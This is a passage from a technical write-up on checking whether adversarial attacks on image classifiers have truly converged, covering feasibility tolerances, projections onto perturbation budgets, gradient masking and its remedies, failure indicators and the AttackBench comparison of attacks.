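The distance to such an image is no longer an upper bound on the robustness radius. Suppose the lead shrinks by 10 for each unit of ℓ∞ distance, and the search is approaching the decision boundary at a distance of 0.0305. The search could stop at 0.0295, where the lead is still 0.01. With a budget of 0.03, the evaluator would count the input as vulnerable because of an image that does not fool the model.

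The size of this error depends on the scale of the logits. Dividing them all by 100 turns a lead of 1 into a lead of 0.01, which passes the test. A model with small logits can therefore appear to have much smaller radii than an otherwise identical model with large ones.

PyGRANSO's rewritten ℓ∞ problem adds another source of error. It minimises a variable t that limits the pixel changes only to within the tolerance, so a result with t = 0.025 could contain a pixel change of 0.035. In the ℓ1 version, where each value has its own tᵢ, a violation of 0.01 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image would make the sum of the tᵢ about 0.55 smaller than the true ℓ1 distance. This is nearly 5% of PyGRANSO's mean ℓ1 radius, but much less than its average advantage over FAB. The evaluator can avoid the problem by computing the distance from the original and perturbed images instead of using the solver's objective.

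To turn a nearly misclassified image into a valid result, the evaluator can move it slightly further from the original along the same line, keeping its pixel values in range, until the prediction changes. The evaluator should then record the new distance from the original as the radius. If the prediction doesn't change within a short distance, the search needs to continue.

### Projecting onto the budget and the pixel range

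In the max-loss form, projection can bring an over-budget image back into the allowed set. This set is the intersection of the norm ball (all points within ε of the original image) and the range of valid pixel values. Attacks often project onto the norm ball and the pixel range one after the other. How well this works depends on the norm.

Take an image with two pixel values, 0.9 and 0.5, and a budget of 0.3. The first value can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches 1. If an attack proposes raising the two values by 0.4 and 0.3, the different projections give these changes:

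| Budget | Ball, then pixel range | Pixel range, then ball | Nearest allowed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.1, 0.3) | (0.1, 0.3) | (0.1, 0.3) |
| ℓ2 | (0.100, 0.180) | (0.095, 0.285) | (0.100, 0.283) |
| ℓ1 | (0.10, 0.10) | (0.05, 0.25) | (0.10, 0.20) |

Under ℓ∞, both constraints limit each pixel value separately. Liang and colleagues prove that projecting in either order gives the nearest allowed point.

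Under ℓ2, clipping and projecting in either order always gives an allowed image. Clipping to the pixel range only makes changes smaller, so the image stays in the ball. Projecting onto the ball shrinks all the changes by the same factor, which moves the image towards the original and keeps it in the pixel range. But neither order reliably gives the nearest allowed point. Projecting first shrinks both changes, leaving an increase of 0.24 in the first value, which clipping then cuts to 0.1. The final change has a length of only 0.21, although 0.3 is allowed. Liang and colleagues found that clipping first gives a much better approximation, and AutoAttack's APGD uses that order.

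The problem is most serious under ℓ1, because ℓ1 attacks tend to change a few pixel values by large amounts and often reach the limits of the pixel range. Two earlier versions of PGD for ℓ1 budgets projected onto the ball first and then clipped to the pixel range. Croce and Hein prove that the resulting point is never further from the original, in ℓ1 distance, than the exact projection, and is strictly closer under fairly weak conditions. In the example, it uses only 0.2 of the budget. The attack effectively cannot reach parts of the allowed set, so it can miss adversarial examples and overstate robustness even though every point it returns is feasible.

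The exact ℓ1 projection reduces every proposed change by the same amount, stopping at zero, and caps each one at the limit of the pixel range. The reduction is the smallest that brings the total within the budget. In the example, a reduction of 0.1 leaves (0.3, 0.2), which the cap turns into (0.1, 0.2). Finding this reduction requires little more than sorting the pixel values, so it takes about the same time as projecting onto the ℓ1 ball alone.

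Croce and Hein simulated the two projections and found the largest differences when a step changed fewer than 50 pixel values. In those cases, the approximate projection landed far inside the ball, while the exact one stayed on its surface. SLIDE, an earlier attack, changed about 31 values per step. Croce and Hein also ran several attacks for 100 iterations against two CIFAR-10 models, using 1,000 test images. Switching to the exact projection improved both the loss and the attack's success in almost all cases. The improvement was slight for the earlier attacks and large for the new version of APGD they introduced.

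A feasibility test can't detect a projection that confines perturbations to only part of the allowed set, because those perturbations are still feasible. An evaluator can look for this problem by recording how much of the budget each surviving perturbation uses. If many use only part of it while the loss is still increasing outward, the projection may be too restrictive. FOSC can also reveal unused budget, provided that its formula covers the whole allowed set.

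### The final check

An evaluator can check each apparent success in the max-loss form with three operations, in this order:

1. **Bring the image into the exact allowed set.** For ℓ∞, clip each pixel value to its own limits. For other norms, project onto both constraints, or clip to the pixel range and then shrink the whole perturbation until it fits the budget. Shrinking is a poor choice for ℓ∞. If one value has changed by 0.04 under a budget of 0.03, it would reduce every other change by a quarter as well.
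2. **Round the pixel values if the threat model requires it.** A threat model states what changes an attacker can make. An attacker who must submit an ordinary 8-bit image file can only use multiples of 1/255, whereas one who feeds numbers directly into the model may not have this restriction.
3. **Classify the resulting image again.** Use the complete model, including any preprocessing, and count a success only if the prediction is still wrong.

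Rounding to whole brightness levels after projection can push a perturbation back over the budget. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 equals 7.65 levels, so a change at the edge of the budget would round to 8 levels and exceed it. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, rounding all 3,072 values typically adds an error of length about 0.06. If this error is unrelated to the perturbation, it increases the length of a perturbation at the edge of the budget from 0.5 to about 0.504.

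Rounding every value towards the original avoids both problems if the original is an 8-bit image, because no change gets larger. It also weakens the attack. An ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about 2.3 levels. Rounding towards the original reduces each change to 2 levels and the length to about 0.43. An evaluator can first round to the nearest level and measure the distance again, then round only some of the values towards the original if the image exceeds the budget.

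A perceptual distance has no projection formula, but the evaluator can search the line between the original image and the returned one. The original is at distance zero, so repeatedly halving the interval between a point within the budget and a point outside it will find an allowed image near the limit, though not necessarily the allowed image closest to the returned one. Rounding can increase a perceptual distance even when every pixel change gets smaller, so the evaluator must measure the distance again after rounding.

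If the image no longer fools the model after these operations, it is a natural starting point for another search within the exact budget. The input counts as a survivor only if that search also fails.

### Four attacks under a perceptual distance

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, introduced three attacks for a perceptual distance called LPIPS. They handle the budget in different ways:

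- Perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD) takes a gradient step and then projects back. It can only approximate both operations.
- The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) subtracts a penalty from the loss when an image exceeds the budget. It adjusts the weight of this penalty to find an adversarial example within the allowed distance.
- Fast-LPA is a quicker version of LPA for adversarial training. It has no projection step.

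Liang and colleagues compared these attacks with PyGRANSO, using constraint folding, on the ImageNet-100 validation set of 5,000 images. They used the budget of 0.5 from the work of Laidlaw and colleagues. In a separate test on 85 images, PyGRANSO had found adversarial examples at much smaller distances on every image, so a good attack should succeed almost everywhere without exceeding the budget. The results were as follows, where a valid success both fools the model and respects the budget:

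| Attack | Violations, margin loss | Valid successes, margin loss | Violations, cross-entropy | Valid successes, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-LPA | 41.6% | 56.8% | 73.8% | 3.54% |
| LPA | 0% | 97.0% | 0% | 80.5% |
| PPGD | 0% | 38.5% | 5.44% | 25.5% |
| PyGRANSO with folding | 0% | 100% | 0.62% | 93.6% |

With the margin loss, discarding Fast-LPA's over-budget images would leave 43.2% of the images without a valid adversarial example, although PyGRANSO found one for every image. If every over-budget image also fooled the model, counting them as successes would give a success rate of 98.4%. That would be closer to the correct rate of 100%, but only because valid adversarial examples exist for these images. At a smaller budget, the same practice could make a robust model look vulnerable.

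Feasibility is a poor guide to an attack's strength. With the margin loss, PPGD never exceeded the budget but had the lowest rate of valid successes. Even that rate may overstate its strength, because Liang and colleagues divide successes by the total number of images, and the model misclassifies about a quarter of them without any attack. If those images count as successes, PPGD's 38.5% is only about 13 or 14 points higher than the rate with unchanged images. PyGRANSO's 100% means that it succeeded on every correctly classified image, whichever way the successes were counted.

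The experiment is the clearest evidence for using a general solver with an unusual distance, but PyGRANSO's lead over LPA is small with the margin loss. Liang and colleagues consider the budget of 0.5 too large to be reasonable, and a smaller one would test the attacks harder. The radii were so far below 0.5 that a tolerance of 0.01 is unlikely to explain PyGRANSO's result, but the tolerance could matter at a budget close to the radii.

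### Choosing a tolerance

Liang and colleagues justify their tolerance of 0.01 with example runs on a CIFAR-10 image under the ℓ2 distance, one for each form of the attack problem. They set the tolerances for stationarity and total violation to 10⁻⁸ so that the solver would continue, and marked when both measures had reached 0.01 and when both had reached 0.001. The objective improved only marginally after the 0.01 mark, so they consider 0.01 a reasonable compromise between speed and quality.

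This is weak support for using 0.01 elsewhere, because 0.01 is only 2% of the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 but can be a third of the budget under ℓ∞. A small improvement in the objective can also change the result for an image whose radius is close to the budget.

An evaluator can repeat the comparison on a subset of perhaps 50 to 100 images. The subset should include some images with a margin loss near zero or a radius near the budget, since their results are the most likely to change. The evaluator runs the solver from the same starting points with tolerances of 0.01 and 0.001, applies the final check to both sets of results, and compares valid successes, radii and running times. If the tighter tolerance changes the results, the evaluator can try 0.0001. Once tightening the tolerance further makes no practical difference, the looser of the last two settings is good enough for the full test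 set.

The feasibility tolerance is easier to choose as a fraction of the budget. For ℓ∞ with ε = 0.03, a tolerance of 0.0003 limits the excess on any one pixel value to 1% of the budget. Another option is to give the solver a slightly smaller budget. An ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.49 and a tolerance of 0.01 can't exceed 0.5, although it may miss adversarial examples that need the last 2% of the full budget. With the same tolerance, an ℓ∞ attack would need its budget reduced from 0.03 to 0.02, which is too large a reduction.

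The feasibility and stationarity tolerances need not be equal. Projection can correct a small constraint violation after the run with almost no computation, but no similar step can finish an incomplete search. For inputs that survive the attack, it is therefore usually better to use extra computation to meet a tighter stationarity tolerance.

Very small tolerances also cause problems. Gurobi's *FeasibilityTol* has a default of 10⁻⁶ and a maximum of 0.01, and according to its documentation, tightening it can greatly increase the number of iterations on numerically difficult problems. According to the manual for Dakota, an optimisation toolkit, a run may end with constraints still violated if *constraint_tolerance* is too small.

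Madabhushi and colleagues use a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ on smooth problems with 200 variables, but a neural network may not compute its outputs that accurately. In single precision, which many networks use, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are about 10⁻⁶ apart, so a logit of that size can't meaningfully satisfy a constraint to within 10⁻⁸. COMSOL's *SNOPT Solver Properties* suggests a larger feasibility tolerance when a problem's functions are known to be inaccurate. For a misclassification constraint, the evaluator can estimate this accuracy by running the same images in single and double precision and checking how much the gap between the two highest logits changes.

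## Finding out why an attack that has stopped improving still fails

An attack can pass the stationarity and feasibility tests at tight tolerances and still miss an adversarial example. Both tests check only the point where the search ended and its immediate surroundings. The missed example may be elsewhere in the allowed set, or the gradient used in the stationarity test may be useless. The evaluator then has to find out what stopped the search.

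### A stationary point far from the maximum

Liang and colleagues give the one-variable example of maximising max(x, 0)² for x between −1 and 1. The function is zero for x ≤ 0 and rises to its maximum of 1 at x = 1. Its derivative, 2·max(x, 0), is also zero for x ≤ 0. A search that ends at x = 0 therefore has a FOSC of 0, even though the function's value there is 0 and its maximum is 1.

At x = 0, a small step h to the right raises the function by h², which a first-order test does not detect. At x = −0.5, no small step changes the function, so no test that checks only nearby points can reveal the maximum. The function is flat in this way over half of the allowed set.

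The function is the squared error of a network with a single ReLU unit of weight 1, on an input of 0 whose correct output is also 0. An evaluator whose attack stopped at x = 0 would report a worst-case error of 0 instead of 1. Liang and colleagues use the example to show how such a failure harms adversarial training. At x = 0 the gradient with respect to the weight is also zero, so training would leave the weight unchanged, whereas training on the true worst case would reduce it.

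If the search instead starts slightly to the right of 0, at x = 0.1, the derivative is 0.2 and FOSC is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. This is well below the remaining gain of 0.99, but enough to show that the search is unfinished. PGD with sign steps of 0.3 then reaches the maximum in three steps.

### A gradient that rounds to zero

The flat region in that example is a property of the function, but rounding can also create one. Suppose a model's logit for the true class exceeds the next highest logit by 110. The softmax then gives the second class a probability of about e⁻¹¹⁰, or 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸. The smallest positive number in single precision is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores this probability as 0 and the true class's probability as exactly 1.

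The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to each logit is the predicted probability of that class, minus 1 if it is the true class. These derivatives are all 0 now, so the gradient with respect to the image is also 0. PGD therefore never moves, yet the original image passes the stationarity test with a FOSC of 0.

The margin loss avoids this problem because its gradient is the difference between the gradients of two logits. If that gradient has an ℓ1 norm of 5,000, a budget of 8/255 could raise the margin loss by about 157 to first order, enough to overcome a lead of 110. Random restarts with cross-entropy would not help if the lead stays above about 104 throughout the allowed set.

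Smaller leads, from about 17 upwards, can make the gradient incomplete. Single precision rounds the probability of the true class to 1, while the rivals keep tiny non-zero probabilities. The computed gradient therefore keeps the part that raises the rivals' logits but loses the part that lowers the true class's logit. With a lead of 50, PGD with sign steps can still take full-sized steps in this incomplete direction. Yet FOSC at the original picture is around 10⁻²⁰, far below any sensible convergence tolerance. The normalised score there is 1, which correctly indicates that the search has yet to begin.

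### Defences that obscure their gradients

Many published defences owed their apparent robustness to gradients that attacks could not use. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed robustness against an attacker who knows the whole model, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence. They distinguish three causes:

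- **Shattered gradients** are missing or incorrect, because the model contains an operation without a useful derivative or computes it inaccurately.
- **Stochastic gradients** change from one run to the next, because the defence makes random choices when it classifies an image.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long computations, such as a defence that repairs the image in many successive steps before classifying it.

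Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially:

| Defence | Data | How it worked | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Compressed, cropped or rebuilt the picture | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | Detected attacks from distances to neighbouring inputs | 5% |
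| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Switched off units at random | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Changed the picture's size and position | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Repaired the picture with a generative model | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Replaced the picture with a similar generated one | 55% |

The first row covers thermometer encoding alone. When combined with adversarial training, its claimed accuracy was 80%, but the new attack cut this to 30%. Plain adversarial training kept 47% at the same budget, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust. Athalye and colleagues suspected that this happened because the attack used during training was weak and didn't expose the model to stronger ones.

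The two remaining defences were that form of adversarial training and a closely related method. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy claimed for either.

They also list five warning signs that an evaluator can look for without knowing how a defence works:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to gradients succeeds more often than one with access.
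- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more points per input, finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A much larger budget does not make the attack much more successful.

The original evaluation of thermometer encoding already contained a sign of masking. Adversarial examples made on a different model reduced the defended model's accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack left it at 80%. Athalye and colleagues caution that such signs may not identify every case of masking.

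### Restoring a useful gradient

The usual remedy for an operation without a useful derivative is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real operation when it computes the model's output, but substitutes a similar, differentiable function when it computes the gradient. If a defence only cleans up the picture, its output is close to its input, so the identity function, whose derivative is 1, often works as the substitute.

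Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth. The derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so PGD cannot move and FOSC is zero. BPDA instead treats the derivative as 1. If a pixel value starts at 0.50 and the classifier's loss increases with the value, steps of 0.02 take it to 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56. The model's output stays the same for the first two steps and changes at the third, when the rounded value becomes 0.6. A flat stretch in the loss curve is therefore normal for such an attack.

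Athalye and colleagues found that the attack has to use the real operation when it computes the output. Using the substitute there as well made the attack much weaker against one defence and completely ineffective against another. BPDA also tends to need more steps, because each gradient is slightly wrong. A FOSC computed from these gradients describes the approximation, so a low score does not show that the search has reached a stationary point of the real model.

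Expectation over transformation (EOT) handles randomness in the model by running it several times at the same point and averaging the gradients. Suppose the derivative for one pixel value is normally distributed across runs, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. A single run then gives the correct sign 54% of the time, an average over 10 runs 62%, and an average over 100 runs 84%. FOSC also needs an averaged gradient when the model is random, because its value from a single run is mostly noise.

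Ten runs per step were enough against stochastic activation pruning. The paper that proposed random resizing had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible, but EOT reduced that model's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%. When a model is random, the evaluator also has to define what counts as a successful attack. Athalye and colleagues tried a strict standard, counting an image only if the model misclassified it ten times out of ten. An image that fools the model 80% of the time would meet this standard only about 11% of the time. Random resizing still had an accuracy of 0% under it.

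When a defence passes the picture through a long repair process g before classifying it, the attack can write the picture as h(z) and optimise z instead. The function h is differentiable and produces only pictures that g leaves unchanged, so the attack does not have to differentiate through g.

### When a better optimiser is not enough

Two years later, most papers proposing a defence included an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) selected thirteen defences from three leading conferences. Almost all the original evaluations had included an adaptive attack, but the new attacks reduced every defence's accuracy to well below the claimed figure. The developers of twelve defences acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

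Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. They kept each attack as close as they could to ordinary gradient steps on a suitable loss, and sorted their changes into six themes, several of which can apply to the same defence:

| Theme | Defences, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Attack the whole defence, including any preprocessing | 7 |
| Concentrate on the components that matter most | 6 |
| Choose an objective that is easier to optimise | 6 |
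| Make sure that a higher loss means a stronger attack | 5 |
| Change the optimiser or its settings | 5 |
| Use a stronger attack in adversarial training | 3 |

A convergence test mainly helps to find problems with the optimiser and its settings, which played a part in five of the thirteen cases. These problems include taking too few steps and following gradients on a loss surface so rough that an attack without gradients works better. In the five cases where the loss was a poor guide to success, even a perfect optimiser could have failed, as in the earlier example where cross-entropy was highest at a correctly classified picture.

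Changing the attack's objective can help against defences that try to detect adversarial examples. The attacker picks an ordinary picture from another class and alters the original until its features at some inner layer match that picture's. A detector that examines those features then has little to distinguish the two. Tramèr and colleagues stress that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, and conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

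### What restarts can find

If the gradients are sound and the loss tracks misclassification, the attack may still have stopped on a plateau or at a poor local maximum. The standard remedy is to rerun it from other starting points. In an example from Liang and colleagues, each random start fails half the time, so five starts all fail about 3% of the time.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, and the loss dipped on the line between any two of them. The allowed set therefore contained many separate maxima of similar height.

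Even 100,000 restarts can miss a higher maximum. If none of them reaches one, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 100,000 starting points lead to one. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, an important region can be much smaller than that. For example, if the loss rises only where 20 particular pixel values have all moved in the right direction, a random start meets that condition about once in a million attempts.

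The experiment also covered only ordinary and adversarially trained networks, which gave PGD useful gradients. On the MNIST model trained with logit squeezing, restarts cut measured accuracy from 39% to 5%, so the attack's starting points clearly mattered. Most evaluations use far fewer restarts. If 5% of starting points lead to an adversarial example, five restarts have a 23% chance of finding one, and fifty have a 92% chance.

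### Six indicators of a failed attack

Pintor and colleagues turned much of this advice into six automatic checks, each with a suggested repair:

| Indicator | When it raises a flag | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the program can't compute it | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more around the input | EOT |
| Silent success | The attack returns a failure but had succeeded earlier in the run | Return the best point found |
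| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for 1% or more of the total progress | More steps or a different step size |
| Transfer failure | The result fools a substitute model but not the real one | Attack the complete defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a budget | Change the loss |

The check for unstable predictions draws s = 100 random points very close to the input and compares their losses L₁, …, L₁₀₀ with the loss L₀ at the input itself:

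V = min( (1/s) Σᵢ |(L₀ − Lᵢ)/L₀|, 1 ).

If L₀ is 2.0 and the nearby losses differ from it by 0.3 on average, V is 15% and the check raises a flag. The paper's text describes sampling from an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.001, but its pseudocode shifts each pixel value independently by up to 0.0005. For a CIFAR-10 image, the pseudocode's changes are about 16 times as large in ℓ2 norm, so an evaluator should state which version they used. V can be misleading when L₀ is close to zero, because even a negligible change in the loss is then a large percentage of L₀.

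Silent success was a common programming error. In 2022, Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of four widely used libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. All four returned only the last point of the run.

Incomplete optimisation is a test of the loss curve. Let B(t) be the best loss found up to step t of an n-step attack that maximises the loss. The check computes

D = (B(n) − B(n − 10)) / (B(n) − B(0)).

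If the best loss rises from 0.20 at the start to 2.15 at step 90 and 2.20 at step 100, the last 10 steps account for 0.05 of the total increase of 2.00. D is therefore 2.5%, and the attack needs to continue.

Using the best loss so far removes the oscillations that make a raw curve hard to read, but D still depends on the length of the run. In a ten-step attack, the last ten steps are the whole run, so D is 100% whenever the attack makes any progress. In a 2,000-step attack whose loss climbs at a constant rate, D is only 0.5%, so the check passes even though the loss is still rising. Comparing the last tenth of the run instead of the last ten steps would avoid this. FOSC can also detect the steady climb.

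The unconstrained attack removes the limit on perturbation size but keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. Every possible image is then allowed, including ordinary images of other classes that the model labels correctly. Adversarial examples must therefore exist, so if the attack fails, it is because the search did not find them.

Pintor and colleagues apply the checks in this order:

1. Before the attack, check ten random images for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions. One flagged image is enough to require a repair.
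2. Run the attack on all the images.
3. Check the results for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. Make the repairs and rerun the attack on the affected images.
4. If these checks find nothing and the attack still fails, run the unconstrained attack on ten images. Again, one failure raises the flag.

A check on ten images can miss a problem that affects only part of the data. If 10% of inputs have unusable gradients, a random sample of ten contains none of them about 35% of the time.

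### What the indicators found

Pintor and colleagues repeated the original evaluations of seven defences on 100 images each, then made the suggested repairs. They also ran APGD with two losses, cross-entropy and the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a margin loss divided by the spread of the largest logits. The columns show the accuracy left after each attack:

| Defence | Flags in the original evaluation | Original | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired |
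|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Input transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
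| Turning a weakness into a strength (a detector) | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Unavailable gradients, then transfer failure | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection (a detector) | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Defensive distillation shows the rounding problem described above. Its loss never changed, so the loss-curve test gave 0 and did not flag the failure. Its predictions were also perfectly stable. Only the gradient check and the unconstrained attack detected the failure. Attacking the logits without the softmax reduced accuracy from 95% to 1%.

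The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps erratically. The original PGD attack found adversarial examples for 23 of the 100 images but then discarded them. Returning them would have lowered the measured accuracy from 67% to about 44%. The repaired attack also averaged the loss over 2,000 random changes to the image at each step and ran for longer, which lowered accuracy to 9%. Two indicators still showed signs of a failing attack, so even 9% may be too high.

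Ensemble diversity trains several networks to differ in their predictions. Its evaluation had used only ten steps of PGD, and increasing this to 100 reduced accuracy from 48% to 0%. The flag alone is weak evidence here, because every ten-step run that makes progress triggers it, but the longer attack shows that it was justified.

The evaluation of the detector called "turning a weakness into a strength" used the raw gradient instead of its sign. With a derivative of 10⁻⁶ and a step size of 0.01, a raw step changes the pixel value by only 10⁻⁸, whereas a sign step changes it by 0.01. When Pintor and colleagues restored the sign and doubled the number of steps to 100, accuracy fell from 77% to 1%. They tested only one of the several detectors in the full defence, so the 1% does not apply to the complete system.

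Neither version of APGD was reliable alone. Distillation kept 99% robust accuracy against the cross-entropy version, and one of the detectors kept 68% against the DLR version, though in each case the other loss worked. Both versions made k-winners-take-all and JPEG compression look far more robust than they are. Since APGD can't differentiate through JPEG compression, Pintor and colleagues ran it on the unprotected network and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the protected one.

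Two evaluations that Pintor and colleagues considered sound raised no flags. One attacked an undefended network and found 0% accuracy under attack, and the other attacked an adversarially trained network and found 48%. They also applied the indicators outside image classification. An attack on a neural network that detects Windows malware raised three flags, while attacks on a linear detector of Android malware and on a network that recognises spoken words raised none.

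The drops in accuracy are large enough that 100 images are sufficient to establish them. The evidence that the indicators work as a general test is weaker. Pintor and colleagues mostly chose defences whose evaluations they already knew to be wrong, and they set the two numerical thresholds by looking at the same models. The threshold for unstable predictions does have a wide margin, since V averaged 41% and 100% on the two erratic models and no more than about 3% on the others. The rate of false alarms remains largely unknown because there were only two sound image evaluations for comparison. Pintor and colleagues also warn that an evaluation without flags may still overstate robustness.

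### Robust models that fail the unbounded test

The hardest result to interpret concerns six further image classifiers, most of them from a public leaderboard of robust models. APGD left each of them with an accuracy between 47% and 90% at a budget of 8/255. None of the first five indicators raised a flag, but the unconstrained attack failed on at least two of the ten images for every model:

| Model | Unconstrained failures, cross-entropy | Unconstrained failures, DLR | Lower of the two accuracies at 8/255 |
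|---|---|---|---|
| Stutz and colleagues | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 90% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 55% |
| Sehwag and colleagues | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 57% |
| Wu and colleagues | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 59% |
| Ding and colleagues | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 47% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 64% |

Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable and recommend attacks adapted to each model. Their argument has some force because the attack failed where success was possible. This means it can get stuck on these models, and the same obstacle might also exist within the budget. The adversarially trained network in the sound evaluation passed the same test, so robust models don't always fail it. That comparison is imperfect, however, because that evaluation used ordinary PGD, not APGD.

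But the unconstrained search covers a far larger region than the images within 8/255 of a real one. Most images in that larger region look nothing like the training data, and the loss may be flat or misleading there even if it is smooth close to real images. The attack's settings may also cause the failure. APGD normally starts with steps of twice the budget, so without a budget the evaluator has to choose the first step size another way, and a poor choice could make the search fail on any model. Most importantly, Pintor and colleagues report no stronger attack that lowers the accuracy of any of the six. For seven earlier defences, they did find adversarial examples, which proved that robustness had been overstated.

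The model by Stutz and colleagues is more suspect than the other five because the unconstrained attack failed on all ten images with both losses, and its accuracy of 90% is far above theirs. Defensive distillation gave the same pattern under cross-entropy before its repair. For the other five, the result is a reason to try different losses and attacks, but it doesn't show that their robust accuracy is too high.

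An evaluator can narrow down why the attack fails by raising the budget in stages. An adversarial example within 16/255 is also a valid solution to the unconstrained problem. If the attack breaks an image at 16/255 but fails on it without a budget, the search is failing far from the data, which is not evidence of masking near the image. Failure at every budget is more worrying. Pintor and colleagues report how many images failed the unconstrained test, but not whether the attack had broken those images at 8/255.

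An ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 allows another check, because an attacker can then turn any picture into uniform grey. The model assigns that grey picture to a single class, so every picture from any other class has an adversarial example within the budget. On a balanced test set with ten classes, true robust accuracy at 0.5 is therefore at most 10%. If measured accuracy is 30%, the attack has missed adversarial examples for at least a fifth of the test set. Repeating the attack at budgets between 8/255 and 0.5 shows whether measured accuracy falls steadily as the budget grows or stays high well beyond the budget of interest. Athalye and colleagues list a long stretch without any fall as one of their warning signs, and it justifies looking for masked gradients at 8/255 itself.

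## Comparing an attack with stronger attacks and known answers

FOSC, PyGRANSO's tolerances and the six failure indicators are mostly checks on a single attack's own behaviour. An evaluator can't use them to find out how far the attack's result is from the best possible one. That requires a reference from outside the run, such as the results of other attacks or a problem whose answer is already known.

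### The best result in a pool of attacks

The simplest reference is the best result from a pool of attacks. The evaluator runs every attack on the same images and keeps the smallest valid distance found for each image. This distance is still only an upper bound on the robustness radius.

The robustness-perturbation curve plots measured robust accuracy against ε. It starts at the model's ordinary accuracy and falls as ε grows. A stronger attack produces a lower curve.

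Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, turn the gap between an attack's curve and the pool's curve into a score. Scionis and colleagues call this score the Attack Optimality Index, or AOI. Let ρ(0) be the ordinary accuracy and ε_min the smallest budget at which the pool's curve reaches zero. Let A be the area under the attack's curve from 0 to ε_min, and A* the area under the pool's curve over the same range. Then

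AOI = (ρ(0)·ε_min − A) / (ρ(0)·ε_min − A*).

An attack that never succeeds within ε_min has an area of ρ(0)·ε_min and an AOI of 0. An attack that matches the pool on every image has an AOI of 1, or 100%.

For example, suppose a model classifies four images correctly and the pool contains two attacks, which find these distances:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Pool's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
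| 2 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Here ε_min is 0.07. The area under each curve equals the average distance, with distances above 0.07 counted as 0.07. The areas are 0.045 for attack A, 0.0475 for attack B and 0.04 for the pool. The AOI is 0.025/0.03, or 83%, for A and 0.0225/0.03, or 75%, for B.

The attack with the higher AOI can be the weaker one at a particular budget. At ε = 0.031, attack A fails on three of the four images and attack B fails on only two, so B gives the tighter estimate of robust accuracy despite its lower AOI.

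The score also depends heavily on the most robust image. If both attacks had found a distance of 0.7 for image 4, with the other distances unchanged, the AOIs would rise to 99.0% and 98.5%, but attack A would still have overstated the radius of image 2 by at least two thirds. An attack with an AOI of 99% can therefore make large errors on individual images, and small differences between high scores can matter.

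### What AttackBench found

AttackBench compares 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and from the attack inventors' own code. Cinà and colleagues ran them on five CIFAR-10 models and the best of them on four ImageNet models. Each attack could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. For attacks that need a fixed perturbation budget, such as APGD, they searched for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeded. The benchmark also records the best adversarial example each attack finds during its run, even if the attack's own code would discard it.

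No attack matched the pool on every image. On CIFAR-10, the best average AOI was 93.2% under ℓ1, 92.9% under ℓ2 and 97.6% under ℓ∞. Different attacks ranked first under different norms, which supports combining several. Nearly all the top attacks choose the step size independently of the gradient's size, and none of the first-ranked attacks used a fixed step size.

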